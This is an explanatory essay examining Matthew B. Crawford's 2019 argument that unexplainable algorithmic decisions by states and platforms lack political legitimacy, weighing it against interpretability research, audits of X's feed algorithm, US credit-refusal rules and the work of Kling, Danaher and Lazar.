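# Matthew B. Crawford's essay "Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy"

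## What the essay argues about explanation and legitimacy

*Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, an essay by the American political theorist Matthew B. Crawford, appeared in the Summer 2019 issue of the journal *American Affairs* (volume III, number 2, pages 73–94). It is about algorithmic governance, the use of computer systems by a state or company to set or enforce the rules people live under. Crawford argues that such power escapes scrutiny, and that it cannot earn the reasoned agreement on which liberal government rests because nobody can explain many of its decisions.

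According to Mars Hill Audio's profile of him, Crawford holds a senior fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, a research centre at the University of Virginia. He studied physics before taking a doctorate in the history of political thought at the University of Chicago, and he became known for *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), a book about the value of manual work. When he wrote the essay, Facebook was promising Congress software that would find and delete hate speech, and Google was planning a model city within Toronto, with sensors throughout. Chatbots were not yet widely used, and the algorithms he has in mind mostly rank search results, score borrowers and moderate posts.

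### Legitimacy and accountability

Political legitimacy is the rightfulness of power, as distinct from its effectiveness. A tax office claims a right to collect money, whereas a gang running a protection racket may have only the power to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative idea from a descriptive one, which it takes from the sociologist Max Weber. For Weber, a regime is legitimate when people have faith in it, which can come from long tradition, a ruler's charisma, or trust in the legality of the system. Surveys and experiments can measure this faith, called perceived legitimacy, but they cannot establish whether the power is rightful.

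Crawford writes about both whether authority is rightful and what people believe about it, sometimes in the same paragraph. His claim that unexplained decisions cannot win rational assent is mostly about rightfulness. But he also hopes to explain why so many people feel angry, put-upon and powerless. That explanation is a claim about what people believe and why, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

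Accountability is a narrower matter, which Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a company that posted its entire ranking code online could still be unaccountable, because publication alone does not put it in front of a body that can question it.

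### The argument

The essay opens with two problems, one of which arises because software resembles impartial rules. Since the English Revolution, Crawford says, liberals have tried to replace the discretion of powerful people with rules, believing that people with discretion will abuse it. Software seems to fulfil that hope because it has no relatives to favour and no grudges to settle, so people who have learned to defer to impartial rules defer to software too. But the procedural liberties that liberals won along with the rules, such as the right to answer a charge, tend to be lost, and authority ends up where nobody can examine it. Crawford means the authority of very large companies as well as that of states.

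The other problem is that even the people who wrote an algorithm often cannot explain its decisions, and people cannot rationally assent to a decision without an explanation. Crawford calls this the more fundamental of the two problems. A legislature could do a good deal about missing scrutiny by ordering companies to disclose their rules and hear appeals, but disclosure achieves much less when a company cannot explain its algorithm's decisions.

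He does not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. In a liberal society, power is rightful only if it can secure the assent of free people.
2. Free people can give rational assent only where someone can state the reasons for a decision and others can question them.
3. Algorithms now make many of the decisions that govern people's lives, including decisions by companies that act much as governments do.
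4. Often nobody, the makers included, can state the reasons for those decisions.
5. Such decisions therefore exercise power without legitimacy.
6. Institutions cannot hold power for long without legitimacy, so they will claim it on some basis other than reasons.
7. The basis now coming into view is the special insight of data scientists, which the public has to take on faith.

The essay's claims about assent and reasons are political philosophy, but whether makers can explain their systems is a question of fact. Crawford qualifies his answer to that question with "often" and "usually", so his conclusion doesn't extend to every system.

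Crawford's central example is a judge's written opinion. A court that merely announced winners would still have power, because bailiffs could make the loser pay. But judges also argue for their decisions, typically over many pages, from law, precedent, common sense and principles that they feel obliged to state and defend. For Crawford, this argument turns fiat into authority, something "capable of securing the assent of a free people".

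The word "capable" matters because losing litigants seldom agree with the opinion against them, so actual agreement can't be the test. The test has to be closer to whether the judge has offered reasons that the loser can examine, dispute on appeal and in principle accept. An opinion also meets Bovens's definition almost point by point, since a higher court can read it, find the error and reverse the ruling. Without the reasons, an appeal is largely guesswork. Similarly, if a bank turns someone down and gives a score instead of an argument, that person has little to dispute except the score.

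Crawford raises the objection that judges may not know why they decide as they do. Human thought emerges from biological processes that nobody can inspect from within. People also confabulate, inventing reasons afterwards and sincerely believing them. Crawford grants this but argues that giving an account of one's reasons is still indispensable to democratic politics.

Crawford's concession that a judge's stated reasons may not be what moved him is bigger than he acknowledges. If he is right, an opinion's value must lie in the public commitment it makes rather than in its accuracy as a report on the judge's mind. Others can test the reasons against the law and hold the judge to them in the next case. But it seems an official could do the same for a machine's output by checking it and writing an opinion in its defence, even if nobody understood the computation underneath. Crawford does not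 consider this possibility, and his case against inscrutable systems needs an answer to it.

Crawford thinks that those in power who cannot give reasons for their decisions will look for a substitute that resembles "priestly divination". Data scientists would take the place of priests, as the people with access to a hidden layer of reality that only a self-taught program can reveal. The comparison is polemical, but it makes the specific point that a layman can obey a priest or rebel against him but cannot argue with him, because the layman has no access to the evidence. Late in the essay, Crawford therefore predicts that demanding trust in the people who tend the algorithms will produce a politics of anticlericalism, as in the French Revolution.

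Crawford admits that people might accept technical competence as a legitimate basis for rule even when they cannot follow it. He objects that liberalism began from the insight that power corrupts, so a society that falls back on trusting its experts has left liberalism behind. He also predicts that people will withhold this trust anyway, since he thinks they are becoming aware of the business interests behind the promise of competence. That prediction is a guess about perceived legitimacy, and the essay offers little evidence for it beyond the protests and populist votes of the 2010s.

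Crawford also concedes that a regime can look legitimate to its citizens without democratic representation, as Europe's absolutist monarchies did for a while in the seventeenth century. Weber would have explained their legitimacy by tradition. Such societies have accepted rule without reasons, but this doesn't undermine Crawford's argument as long as he claims only that a society that wants to remain liberal cannot.

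### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

A decision system is opaque when the people it affects cannot understand how it works. Opacity has three sources, which Crawford mostly does not distinguish. The first is secrecy, where somebody understands the system but won't explain it. The second is complexity, where the facts may be available but are too numerous or too tangled for most people to follow. The third is inscrutability, where even the designer can look at every number inside a trained model and still not know why it gave the answer it did.

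Crawford takes his example of secrecy, credit agencies, from the law professor Frank Pasquale. In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) points out that a bad credit score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the borrower will never understand exactly how the agency arrived at the score. Meanwhile, companies learn more and more about the borrower. Crawford borrows Pasquale's comparison of this arrangement to a one-way mirror.

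Pasquale describes several ways a firm can keep outsiders from seeing what it does. It can lock its information away, rely on legal duties of confidentiality, or obfuscate, for example by answering a request with thirty million pages of documents. He calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility". It is remediable in that people created it, often for profit, and the law can undo at least some of it. A 2015 review on the blog mathbabe observed that Pasquale focuses on secrecy itself as a means of power, whereas the reviewer focused on the models. Pasquale also holds that complexity matters less than secrecy at technology companies. His work therefore strongly supports Crawford's complaint about missing scrutiny but only weakly supports the complaint Crawford considers more fundamental.

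Finance offers the purest examples of complexity. A prospectus may run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents, which refer to others in turn. A patient analyst could often make sense of it. Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity where it defeats disclosure, and he suggests that some transactions may be too complex to allow at all. Crawford also blames "sheer complexity" when he says that authors cannot follow their own algorithms, but he then turns immediately to machine learning, where the difficulty is different.

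A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights by trial and error over many examples. Crawford describes the training well enough, but he wrongly likens what the units pass along to the fire/don't-fire connections of an animal brain. He repeated the comparison in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2021, adding the word "binary". The New Atlantis published an adapted version of the testimony as *Defying the Data Priests*.

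Frank Rosenblatt developed units like that in the 1950s and 1960s and called them perceptrons. Modern networks generally use units that pass graded numbers. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, shows why with the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The person gives good weather a weight of 6, company a weight of 2 and nearby public transport a weight of 2, and goes if the total exceeds 5. A perceptron outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. A graded unit of the kind the textbook uses subtracts 5 from the total to get $z$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Good weather alone makes $z = 1$ and the output about 0.73. Company and transport without good weather make $z = -1$ and the output about 0.27.

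Learning depends on the graded output. Suppose only the weather is good, and training lowers its weight from 5.1 to 4.9. The perceptron's output flips from 1 to 0, which can upset everything downstream in ways that are hard to control, while the graded unit's output falls only from about 0.52 to 0.48. Because small changes in the weights make small changes in the output, training can improve the whole network in tiny steps.

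The error doesn't weaken Crawford's argument, since an on/off network of the same size would be no easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out what happens inside such models. It traces the difficulty to training, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn. No engineer wrote down the rule that the network follows, so a court that ordered the company to hand over everything would receive a very long list of weights.

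The problem is only partly solved in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Researchers can identify some internal features, trace some mechanisms and edit particular facts, but Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. They give the example of networks that had learned an algebraic task, operations on mathematical groups. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but researchers have to test case by case whether those reasons match the computation. Crawford's 2019 claim that the logic is "usually opaque" even to an algorithm's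 creators still describes trained networks well, but his 2021 claim that it is "impossible to reconstruct" is too strong.

Crawford calls inscrutability a more fundamental problem than secrecy, but his examples illustrate it less well than the technology itself does. The essay treats credit scoring and Google's search ranking mainly as secrets, and he accepts that Google has to keep its ranking methods secret because website owners would otherwise game them. Facebook's hate-speech detector comes closer to inscrutability, but he objects mainly to how people apply the label "hate speech".

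### Who is the author?

Crawford writes of "authorless control" and says that nobody has to take responsibility for a judgment made by an algorithm. He thinks managers like such judgments for that reason, and would ideally have an outside vendor supply the software. Yet he also insists that particular people wrote Google's search algorithms and constantly adjust them, assessing the results by their own standards. These claims don't flatly contradict each other, because he calls authorless control a "conceit". Read charitably, he means that people control the system all along and are protected by the appearance that nobody does. But that reading fits poorly with the self-taught program whose logic is "beyond human knowing", because that logic really has no human author.

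It makes a practical difference whether a company withholds its reasons or can't identify them. If Google's engineers push a website down the rankings because they judge it poor, they have reasons, and only secrecy keeps the site's owner from learning them. A court or a legislature could demand that the company disclose them. If a trained model pushes the site down and no engineer can say why, the company can still answer for choosing the model, testing it and keeping it in use. But it can't give the owner reasons for this decision the way a judge gives a litigant reasons for a ruling. Many real systems involve both problems.

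Crawford proposes no remedy for either situation. He ends the American Affairs essay by warning that if argument has become impotent, what remains is "a simple contest for power". Pasquale gives one chapter to legal strategies against black-box firms and another to the politics of what he calls an intelligible society, and he admits that his reforms would cost time and money. Crawford offers nothing comparable, so his standard stays vague. A bank might meet it by publishing its scoring formula or by having a loan officer review each refusal and write out reasons, or perhaps only by giving up trained models. Crawford does not say which of these would make a refusal legitimate. Two years later, he left the question "Who rules?" with a Senate subcommittee responsible for competition policy, and disclaimed any expertise in antitrust.

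## Agencies, platforms and the question of who rules

Crawford's question about who rules comes from an older American dispute over the administrative state, the government agencies that make and apply binding rules under powers delegated by a legislature. Conservative lawyers have long complained that these agencies let officials govern without persuading anyone. In his American Affairs essay, Crawford argues that technology companies now govern in much the same way, and that elections and courts do little to restrain them.

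### The analogy with government agencies

Crawford takes the case against agencies from *The Administrative Threat*, by the Columbia law professor Philip Hamburger. Hamburger argues that the executive may use force to carry out the law, but only Congress and the courts may create legal obligations. In his view, agencies create them anyway, and so bind people while avoiding most of the Constitution's procedural protections. He compares this with the prerogative power that James I of England exercised partly through the Star Chamber. He calls such power absolute because it operates outside the law, even if it has limits.

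Hamburger says rulers want this kind of power because they are always tempted to "exert more power with less effort". Crawford focuses mostly on the effort agencies save rulers, which is the work of persuading other people. That work makes up most of democratic politics. He thinks progressives are especially prone to impatience with it, because they want to transform society and existing majorities hold them back. He cites Hamburger's argument that Woodrow Wilson wanted to shift power to agencies because more people were getting the vote. Crawford adds that conservatives have lawless enthusiasms of their own but don't usually pursue them through agencies.

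Crawford also has a cultural explanation. Americans used to belong to unions, lodges and volunteer fire departments that elected their officers and judged their own disputes. Salaried professionals now run most such bodies, and he believes this change got people used to institutions they have no part in. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that the change made anyone more willing to accept algorithms.

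Crawford says he is "not competent to say" whether Hamburger is right about the law, and notes that Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks he is wrong. The usual answer to Hamburger is that Congress passed the statutes under which agencies act, and that courts can overturn the agencies' actions. If that answer is right, comparing a company to an agency is not much of a criticism. Crawford can still make his point about effort, which doesn't depend on the Constitution. But the comparison may be too favorable to the companies, since agencies must by law give reasons for many of their decisions, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee them.

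### Platforms as governments

A platform firm is a company such as Google or Facebook that runs a service many others must use to communicate or trade. Each new user makes the service more useful to the rest, so people gather on one service and find it hard to leave. Crawford accepts that the firms won their positions by innovating, but he thinks their profits now come from holding those positions and from the data they collect there. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook is in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company", because it sets policies for a very large community.

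Facebook resembles an agency in that it writes rules about speech and punishes people who break them. But it can't jail anyone, and a legislature can overrule it, so it lacks sovereignty in the ordinary sense of final authority over a territory. Crawford uses the word more loosely. He borrows from the journalist Jacob Siegel the idea that people who hand public services to technology companies lose power over "the institutions we have to live inside", and he calls that loss a matter of sovereignty. A company can cause this loss without having final authority.

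To explain how, Crawford turns to *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which James C. Scott described how modern states made their populations "legible". Earlier rulers knew little about who their subjects were, what land they held or what it yielded, and this limited what they could control. Modern states acquired that knowledge by recording people and property in standard forms. Such records always simplify, and Scott warns that officials may then try to make life fit them, so that a neighbourhood loses whatever the planners' records left out.

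Crawford's example of a company doing the same work is Google, which planned a district in Toronto. Data scientists would use data from the district's sensors to predict demand for heat and electricity, manage traffic and automate waste disposal. Crawford grants that this could improve city planning, but he is troubled that Google would own the data. Without that ownership, he says, the company would have had no business reason to build anything.

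In 2017 a public body called Waterfront Toronto gave Sidewalk Labs, which shared a parent company with Google, the right to plan the district. Residents and civil-liberties campaigners objected to the company's plans for the data, and in October 2019 Waterfront Toronto limited it to twelve acres, a fraction of the area it wanted. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, and the district was never built.

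Scott might have expected something like this. He argued that grand schemes end in disaster when an authoritarian state imposes them on a civil society too weak to resist, and Toronto had neither an authoritarian state nor a weak civil society. Because of the pandemic, we can't know whether the opponents would have won, but they had forced concessions before it began. The smart city is therefore a weaker example for Crawford than the services he discusses elsewhere, such as search engines, whose users have no equivalent of Waterfront Toronto to bargain for them.

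### The claim about progressive norms

The most contentious part of the essay is about whose values the algorithms enforce. Crawford thinks judgments with no identifiable author appeal to managers because they have to answer, sometimes in court, for conflicts over race, sex and speech inside their institutions. He therefore expects institutions to want more automation as politics becomes more bitter. He argues that putting a norm into a computer makes it look objective, so anyone who objects seems irrational or even unwell. He also thinks progressive norms keep changing, so people never become sure enough of their own judgment to resist.

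Crawford's evidence is a handful of anecdotes. He mentions Zuckerberg's promise to Congress that software would delete hate speech, a program that checks film scripts for equitable gender roles, and a start-up that offered to take harassment complaints without a human listener. These examples show that people were selling such products in 2019, but not that managers bought them to escape blame.

Crawford has more evidence about Google, from "Google.gov", an article by the law professor Adam J. White. White described how hundreds of people moved between Google and the Obama administration over eight years. He argued that both treated social problems as engineering problems, to be settled by facts and objective reasoning. Crawford also cites a 2007 speech at Google in which Obama said Americans would make good decisions if the president used his position to "give them good information". Crawford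 argues that a politician who tries to persuade accepts that his opponents hold a different view, whereas someone who curates information assumes they have failed to process the facts. Crawford says he voted for Obama in 2008 and objects to this style of politics rather than to particular policies.

The movement of staff between Google and the administration is good evidence that the two were close, and the speech suggests they shared an outlook. Neither shows what Google's search results favoured, and Crawford gives no measurement of that.

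### Which way the feeds lean

Researchers have measured political lean most thoroughly on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X. Their results don't directly cover Google or workplace software, but they are relevant to the wider suspicion that Silicon Valley's algorithms push people to the left, and most of the results suggest the opposite.

When Twitter began ranking its home feed by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared that group with users of the ranked feed between April and August 2020. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party's legislators more than that of their left-wing rivals. In the seventh, Germany, there was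 no significant difference. In Canada, ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43 percent and the Conservatives' by 167 percent. Individual politicians on the right did no better than those on the left, but the party totals could still differ because politicians' audiences overlap. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter, and the data come from the year after Crawford's essay, well before Musk bought the company.

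The tilt was still there in November 2024, when Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). A language model operated each account, playing a particular kind of American. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 percent of the chronological feed, and their share was 23.3 percent higher, in relative terms, in the algorithmic feed. The share of left-leaning posts did not rise significantly. Right-leaning posts gained about as much among left-leaning accounts as among right-leaning ones, so X was not simply giving people what they already liked. All the accounts were new, however, and X may treat established users differently.

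Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another audit from the same election, found a more even pattern among the users X recommended most to its test accounts. Left-leaning accounts saw more of the left and less of the right, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. The boost was slightly larger on the left, at about 37 percent compared with 30 percent on the right.

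A feed can lean right without anyone having designed it to. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) re-examined feeds that 806 American Twitter users had shared in February 2023. The algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. Agitating posts did well, as did accounts that Musk replied to or reposted. Among 376 users matched to balance left and right, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. These are correlations, but they suggest that an account's posting style and connection to Musk mattered more than its politics.

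The feed also changed some people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties stayed the same. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the effects on opinion were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after only seven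 weeks.

The evidence on how X ranks posts counts against the idea that algorithms serve progressive opinion. Crawford's claim about moderation is harder to test with that evidence, because ranking posts and deleting them are separate operations. A company could remove posts by progressive standards while its ranking favoured angry conservatives, and Twitter may have done both before Musk bought it.

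### After the companies changed course

Facebook's moderation was one of Crawford's best examples in 2019. In January 2025 Zuckerberg reversed much of it, announcing that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on speech about immigration and gender. He said automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, because he now thought they removed too much.

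Later that month Zuckerberg, Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google stood behind Trump at his second inauguration. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. The order applies only to federal purchases, but it gives any company that wants the government's business a reason to change its models. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a summer 2026 opinion essay in The New Atlantis, argues that technology companies now set the administration's priorities while the social conservatives in the same coalition get very little.

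Crawford saw a "symbiotic affinity" between algorithmic governance and progressive business. If the two depended on each other, Meta should have found it hard to keep the algorithms and drop the progressive norms, but Zuckerberg did so with an announcement. This weakens the partisan claim but lends some support to the structural one, that these companies govern people who have no say in the rules. Facebook's users didn't vote on either the old speech rules or the new ones, and conservatives who preferred the new rules had no more control over them than progressives who hated them.

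The audits of X also support the structural claim, because researchers had to create more than a thousand fictitious users to learn which way one feed leaned. X has since published code for its recommendation system, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify it without the trained weights and the production data.

Crawford's essay contains a version of the partisan claim that fits these developments better. In what he calls a "more Marxian line", he suggests that managers use progressive norms to extend their own authority rather than serving those norms. People who use norms this way can replace them when their interests change. Even so, the changes of 2025 came from owners and a president, not from the administrators he had in mind. His account of populism as a rejection of Google's guidance fits less well, because on X the algorithm was moving some users towards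 Trump's side.

### How Crawford restated the argument

Crawford had already made the structural argument on its own in his Senate testimony of June 2021. The testimony, as published in The New Atlantis, repeats the essay's passages about the judge's opinion and the one-way mirror almost word for word, but leaves out progressive norms and "Google.gov". Since the hearing was about smart homes, he talked instead about a bed with a sixteen-page privacy policy. He also asked whether the United States could tolerate "a rival government within its territory". He recalled that the American revolutionaries had opposed the monopolies the Crown granted to trading companies, a point he credited to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar.

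This version is harder to dismiss as partisan, but it is less candid about the law. Crawford told the senators that all the arguments conservatives make about the administrative state also apply to algorithmic governance. He did not mention that two years earlier he had felt unable to judge one of the main arguments, Hamburger's.

Crawford (2024) made the partisan claim more strongly in *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government*, a longer essay published in July 2024 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The essay reprints much of the 2019 text on norms and "Google.gov" nearly verbatim, but drops Scott and Toronto. He now says the Democrats have co-opted Big Tech as their "narrative-enforcement arm". He cites the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk had released to journalists, and the images from Google's Gemini that showed only non-white people when users asked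 for American founders. Gemini is a fair example of a company's values overriding accuracy, and Trump's order used the same kind of case a year later. But the charge against Big Tech as a whole was already out of date. Musk had owned Twitter since 2022, and he endorsed Trump later in July 2024.

The main new idea in the Heritage essay comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". People under such rule can suffer real harm and find no one to argue with or blame. Crawford thinks AI will spread this kind of rule worldwide. He notes that algorithmic governance is older than ChatGPT and says the same basic issues apply as AI spreads into every part of life. Arendt's phrase fits an inscrutable model that turns down a loan. It fits X much less well, since the owner's posts gained so much from the algorithm. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge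 about the Democrats, because a company that works for a political party has somebody in charge.

The essay's ending is also new. In 2019 Crawford rested his case on liberal ideas about reasons and assent. Now he says he can find no clear principle for resisting the degradation of human beings without the Christian idea that God made them in his image. That may persuade believers, but it gives secular readers less reason to agree than the earlier argument did.

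By December 2025, Crawford's subject had shifted from explanation to ownership. RealClearBooks published the opening of his new essay as *Ownership of the Means of Thinking* (2025). In it, he says the business case for AI rests on the hope of replacing human judgment. He expects AI to "extend the logic of oligopoly into cognition" because building such systems takes so much data and capital. Leithart's *Ownership After AI* (2026) describes Crawford's examples, such as BMW's plan to charge a subscription for heated seats. A driver who pays monthly depends on staying on good terms with the manufacturer, and people who rent their tools for thinking would depend on AI companies in the same way.

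Crawford still discusses legitimacy, but now as one consequence among several, and his view of experts has changed. In 2019 he expected data scientists to become a new priesthood, but he now expects AI to unsettle institutions that base their authority on expertise, including universities.

In February 2026 Crawford joined the Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank on the right. Gervasini (2026), in *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*, quotes him saying at the launch that "we need to put on our political economy hats", because AI would intensify trends already well established. The council's 19 members hold differing views and speak only for themselves, and Crawford did not write its founding statement. Boyd, in *Off-Loading Ourselves*, asks what it means to be human before asking what to do about AI, questions only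 loosely related to who rules.

### Reception

The 2019 essay appears to have drawn few direct replies, mostly from the American right and from libertarians, including the economist Arnold Kling. Leithart's post on the 2025 essay is largely a sympathetic summary. Much of the attention has come from a small circle. The New Atlantis published "Google.gov" in 2018, Crawford's testimony in 2021, and the AEI council's statement, as *Offloading Ourselves*, in 2026. Its editor, Ari Schulman, sits on the council with Crawford. Crawford has addressed a Senate hearing and two think tanks, but replies from the progressives he criticises are much harder to find.

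## Whether an unexplained decision lacks legitimacy

Crawford's argument depends on the inference that a decision nobody can explain is not legitimate. The economist Arnold Kling answered him directly in a short blog post. Academic philosophers and lawyers have examined the same inference at much greater length, though not in response to Crawford, and one of them did so three years before him. Some of their footnotes cite a different Crawford, the AI scholar Kate Crawford.

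### Kling's answer

Kling, in *Martin Gurri watch*, agrees that people want to know who made a decision and why, and that a company hiding behind an algorithm will probably make the public more distrustful. But he points out that lenders have long used algorithms, and they list the top three reasons when they refuse someone. He would prefer Google and Facebook not to censor anyone. If they do, he thinks they should also give specific reasons, instead of a vague claim that someone "violated our terms of service".

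In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, give refused credit applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The law sets no fixed number of reasons and makes no exception for trained models.

Suppose a lender scores people on four factors and accepts anyone with at least 140 points out of 200. One applicant gets 123.

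| Factor | Maximum | Applicant's score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Debt | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 123 | 77 |

The lender would name debt, payment history and length of history, in that order. With these reasons, she can spot and dispute the mistake if the lender has somebody else's debts on file. If the file is right, she could gain the missing 17 points by paying off debt. Length of history would help less, since even a perfect score there would add only 10 points.

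The list also depends on what the lender compares her with. Points lost are measured against a perfect score, but the official commentary on Regulation B has long suggested using averages, such as the average for people who only just passed. If those people average 70 for payment history, 30 for debt, 25 for length of history and 15 for recent applications, the applicant is 20 points below average on payment history, 5 below on debt, and above average on everything else. Payment history becomes the main reason and length of history drops off the list, though both lists are accurate.

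She can't learn from either list why payment history counts for four times as much as recent applications, or why the pass mark is 140 rather than 120, which would have let her pass. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, distinguishes five things that a government using such a system might have to justify: the decision in a particular case, the rule behind it, the goal the system pursues, how well its designers trained it to reach that goal, and its effects on society. The same distinctions apply to a lender. Kling's list covers the particular case and a little of the rule. An applicant could accept every reason on it and still object that the lender has no right to set the standard.

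Pamuk also sees a danger in telling people how to get a better result. The applicant could gain her 17 points by changing either her debt or her payment history. If the lender mentions only one, it influences how she runs her finances without having to defend the rule. One of Kling's commenters called explanations in general "the spoonful of sugar that helps the medicine go down". A list of reasons could indeed make people more willing to accept a lender's power without making that power more legitimate.

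Scorecards like this one are easy to explain because the points add up. In a trained model, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose a model takes 30 points off a person's score if she has both heavy debt and late payments, but none if she has only one of them. Someone with both could recover the 30 points by clearing the debt or by having a clean payment record, and doing both would recover no more. No single number describes the debt's effect on her score, because the debt lowers it by 30 points if she also has late payments and otherwise doesn't change it.

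SHAP, a popular method, handles this by averaging over the orders in which the factors could change, which here gives debt and late payments 15 points each. Suppose a short credit history takes another 20 points off, whatever else is in her file. It becomes her top reason, even though clearing the debt would gain her more points. Real models can have many such interactions. Pamuk adds that experts often explain a complex model by building a simpler one to imitate it, with no guarantee that the imitation is close enough. A lender can still give three reasons, but they depend partly on the method it used to find them.

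Kling's proposal would therefore do much to address secret rules and simple scores, but less about the trained models that worried Crawford most.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher made a more formal version of the argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He sets aside the worry that organisations collect data in secret, which he thinks is mainly about privacy. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

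Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make power legitimate, and some people are better at reaching them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund objects that power must be justifiable to people in terms they can understand. Danaher applies this objection to algorithms that are favoured for their accuracy. To the suggestion that programmers are the real rulers, he answers that this would just be epistocracy again. Crawford's priesthood of data scientists is much the same idea.

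Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any free shelf space, so workers can't find anything without its directions. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but none of them could follow how the software works. Danaher thinks this general understanding would not be enough if a tax authority used an algorithm to pick out suspected evaders. He argues that because citizens are moral equals, they must be able to scrutinise the factors that bring someone under suspicion, though they don't need every detail of the program.

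Danaher's conclusion is milder than Crawford's. He thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures, so if an algorithm catches more tax evaders or is less prejudiced than the inspectors, that counts in its favor against the loss of understanding. He doubts that people should dismantle such systems. He also doubts that any single fix, such as human review, would restore enough understanding, though he allows that several together might.

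### Lazar on power that people can check

Danaher's claim that people must be able to understand how they are governed comes largely from existing theories of legitimacy. Lazar (2022) argues for it more fully in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starting with power. Someone who can shape other people's lives when they can't shape his in return puts their freedom at risk, becomes their superior, and leaves them with less control over their common life. Good results don't remove the problem, because even a benevolent dictator has this kind of power. So anyone who governs must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern, which for Lazar comes from democratic authorisation.

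The next step in the argument is that people can't hold a ruler to limits they can't check, or meaningfully authorise something they know nothing about. Governing power must therefore be publicly checkable, at least when the stakes are high. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. This requires explanations, which those in power therefore owe the community.

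Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, but he has no way of showing that the town appointed him. Lazar argues that the town, despite appointing him, has failed to give him authority. If that is right, secrecy can prevent power from being legitimate, as well as hide whether it is.

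Crawford pictures a losing litigant who deserves an argument for the decision. Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community as a whole, so the powerful needn't explain each decision as they make it, as long as they could. Often they can explain the whole system: which rules it applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a result, and which people are responsible. One of Lazar's examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out welfare debt notices based on averaged incomes. An explanation of the scheme showed that it was applying a rule it should not have applied.

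As Lazar says, none of this requires anyone to explain the computation inside an inscrutable model. His argument is stronger than Crawford's because it shows what is wrong with unexplained power even when the decisions are correct. But it rules out less, since an agency could use an inscrutable model and still meet much of the requirement. Lazar does think that relying on such models makes a community less self-determining. He compares it to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well, without understanding his own choices.

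Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, whereas Crawford tends to write as if a decision either has it or doesn't. Lazar's view fits the lending example better. A lender that publishes and defends its weights has more legitimacy than one that only lists reasons, which has more than one that gives only a score.

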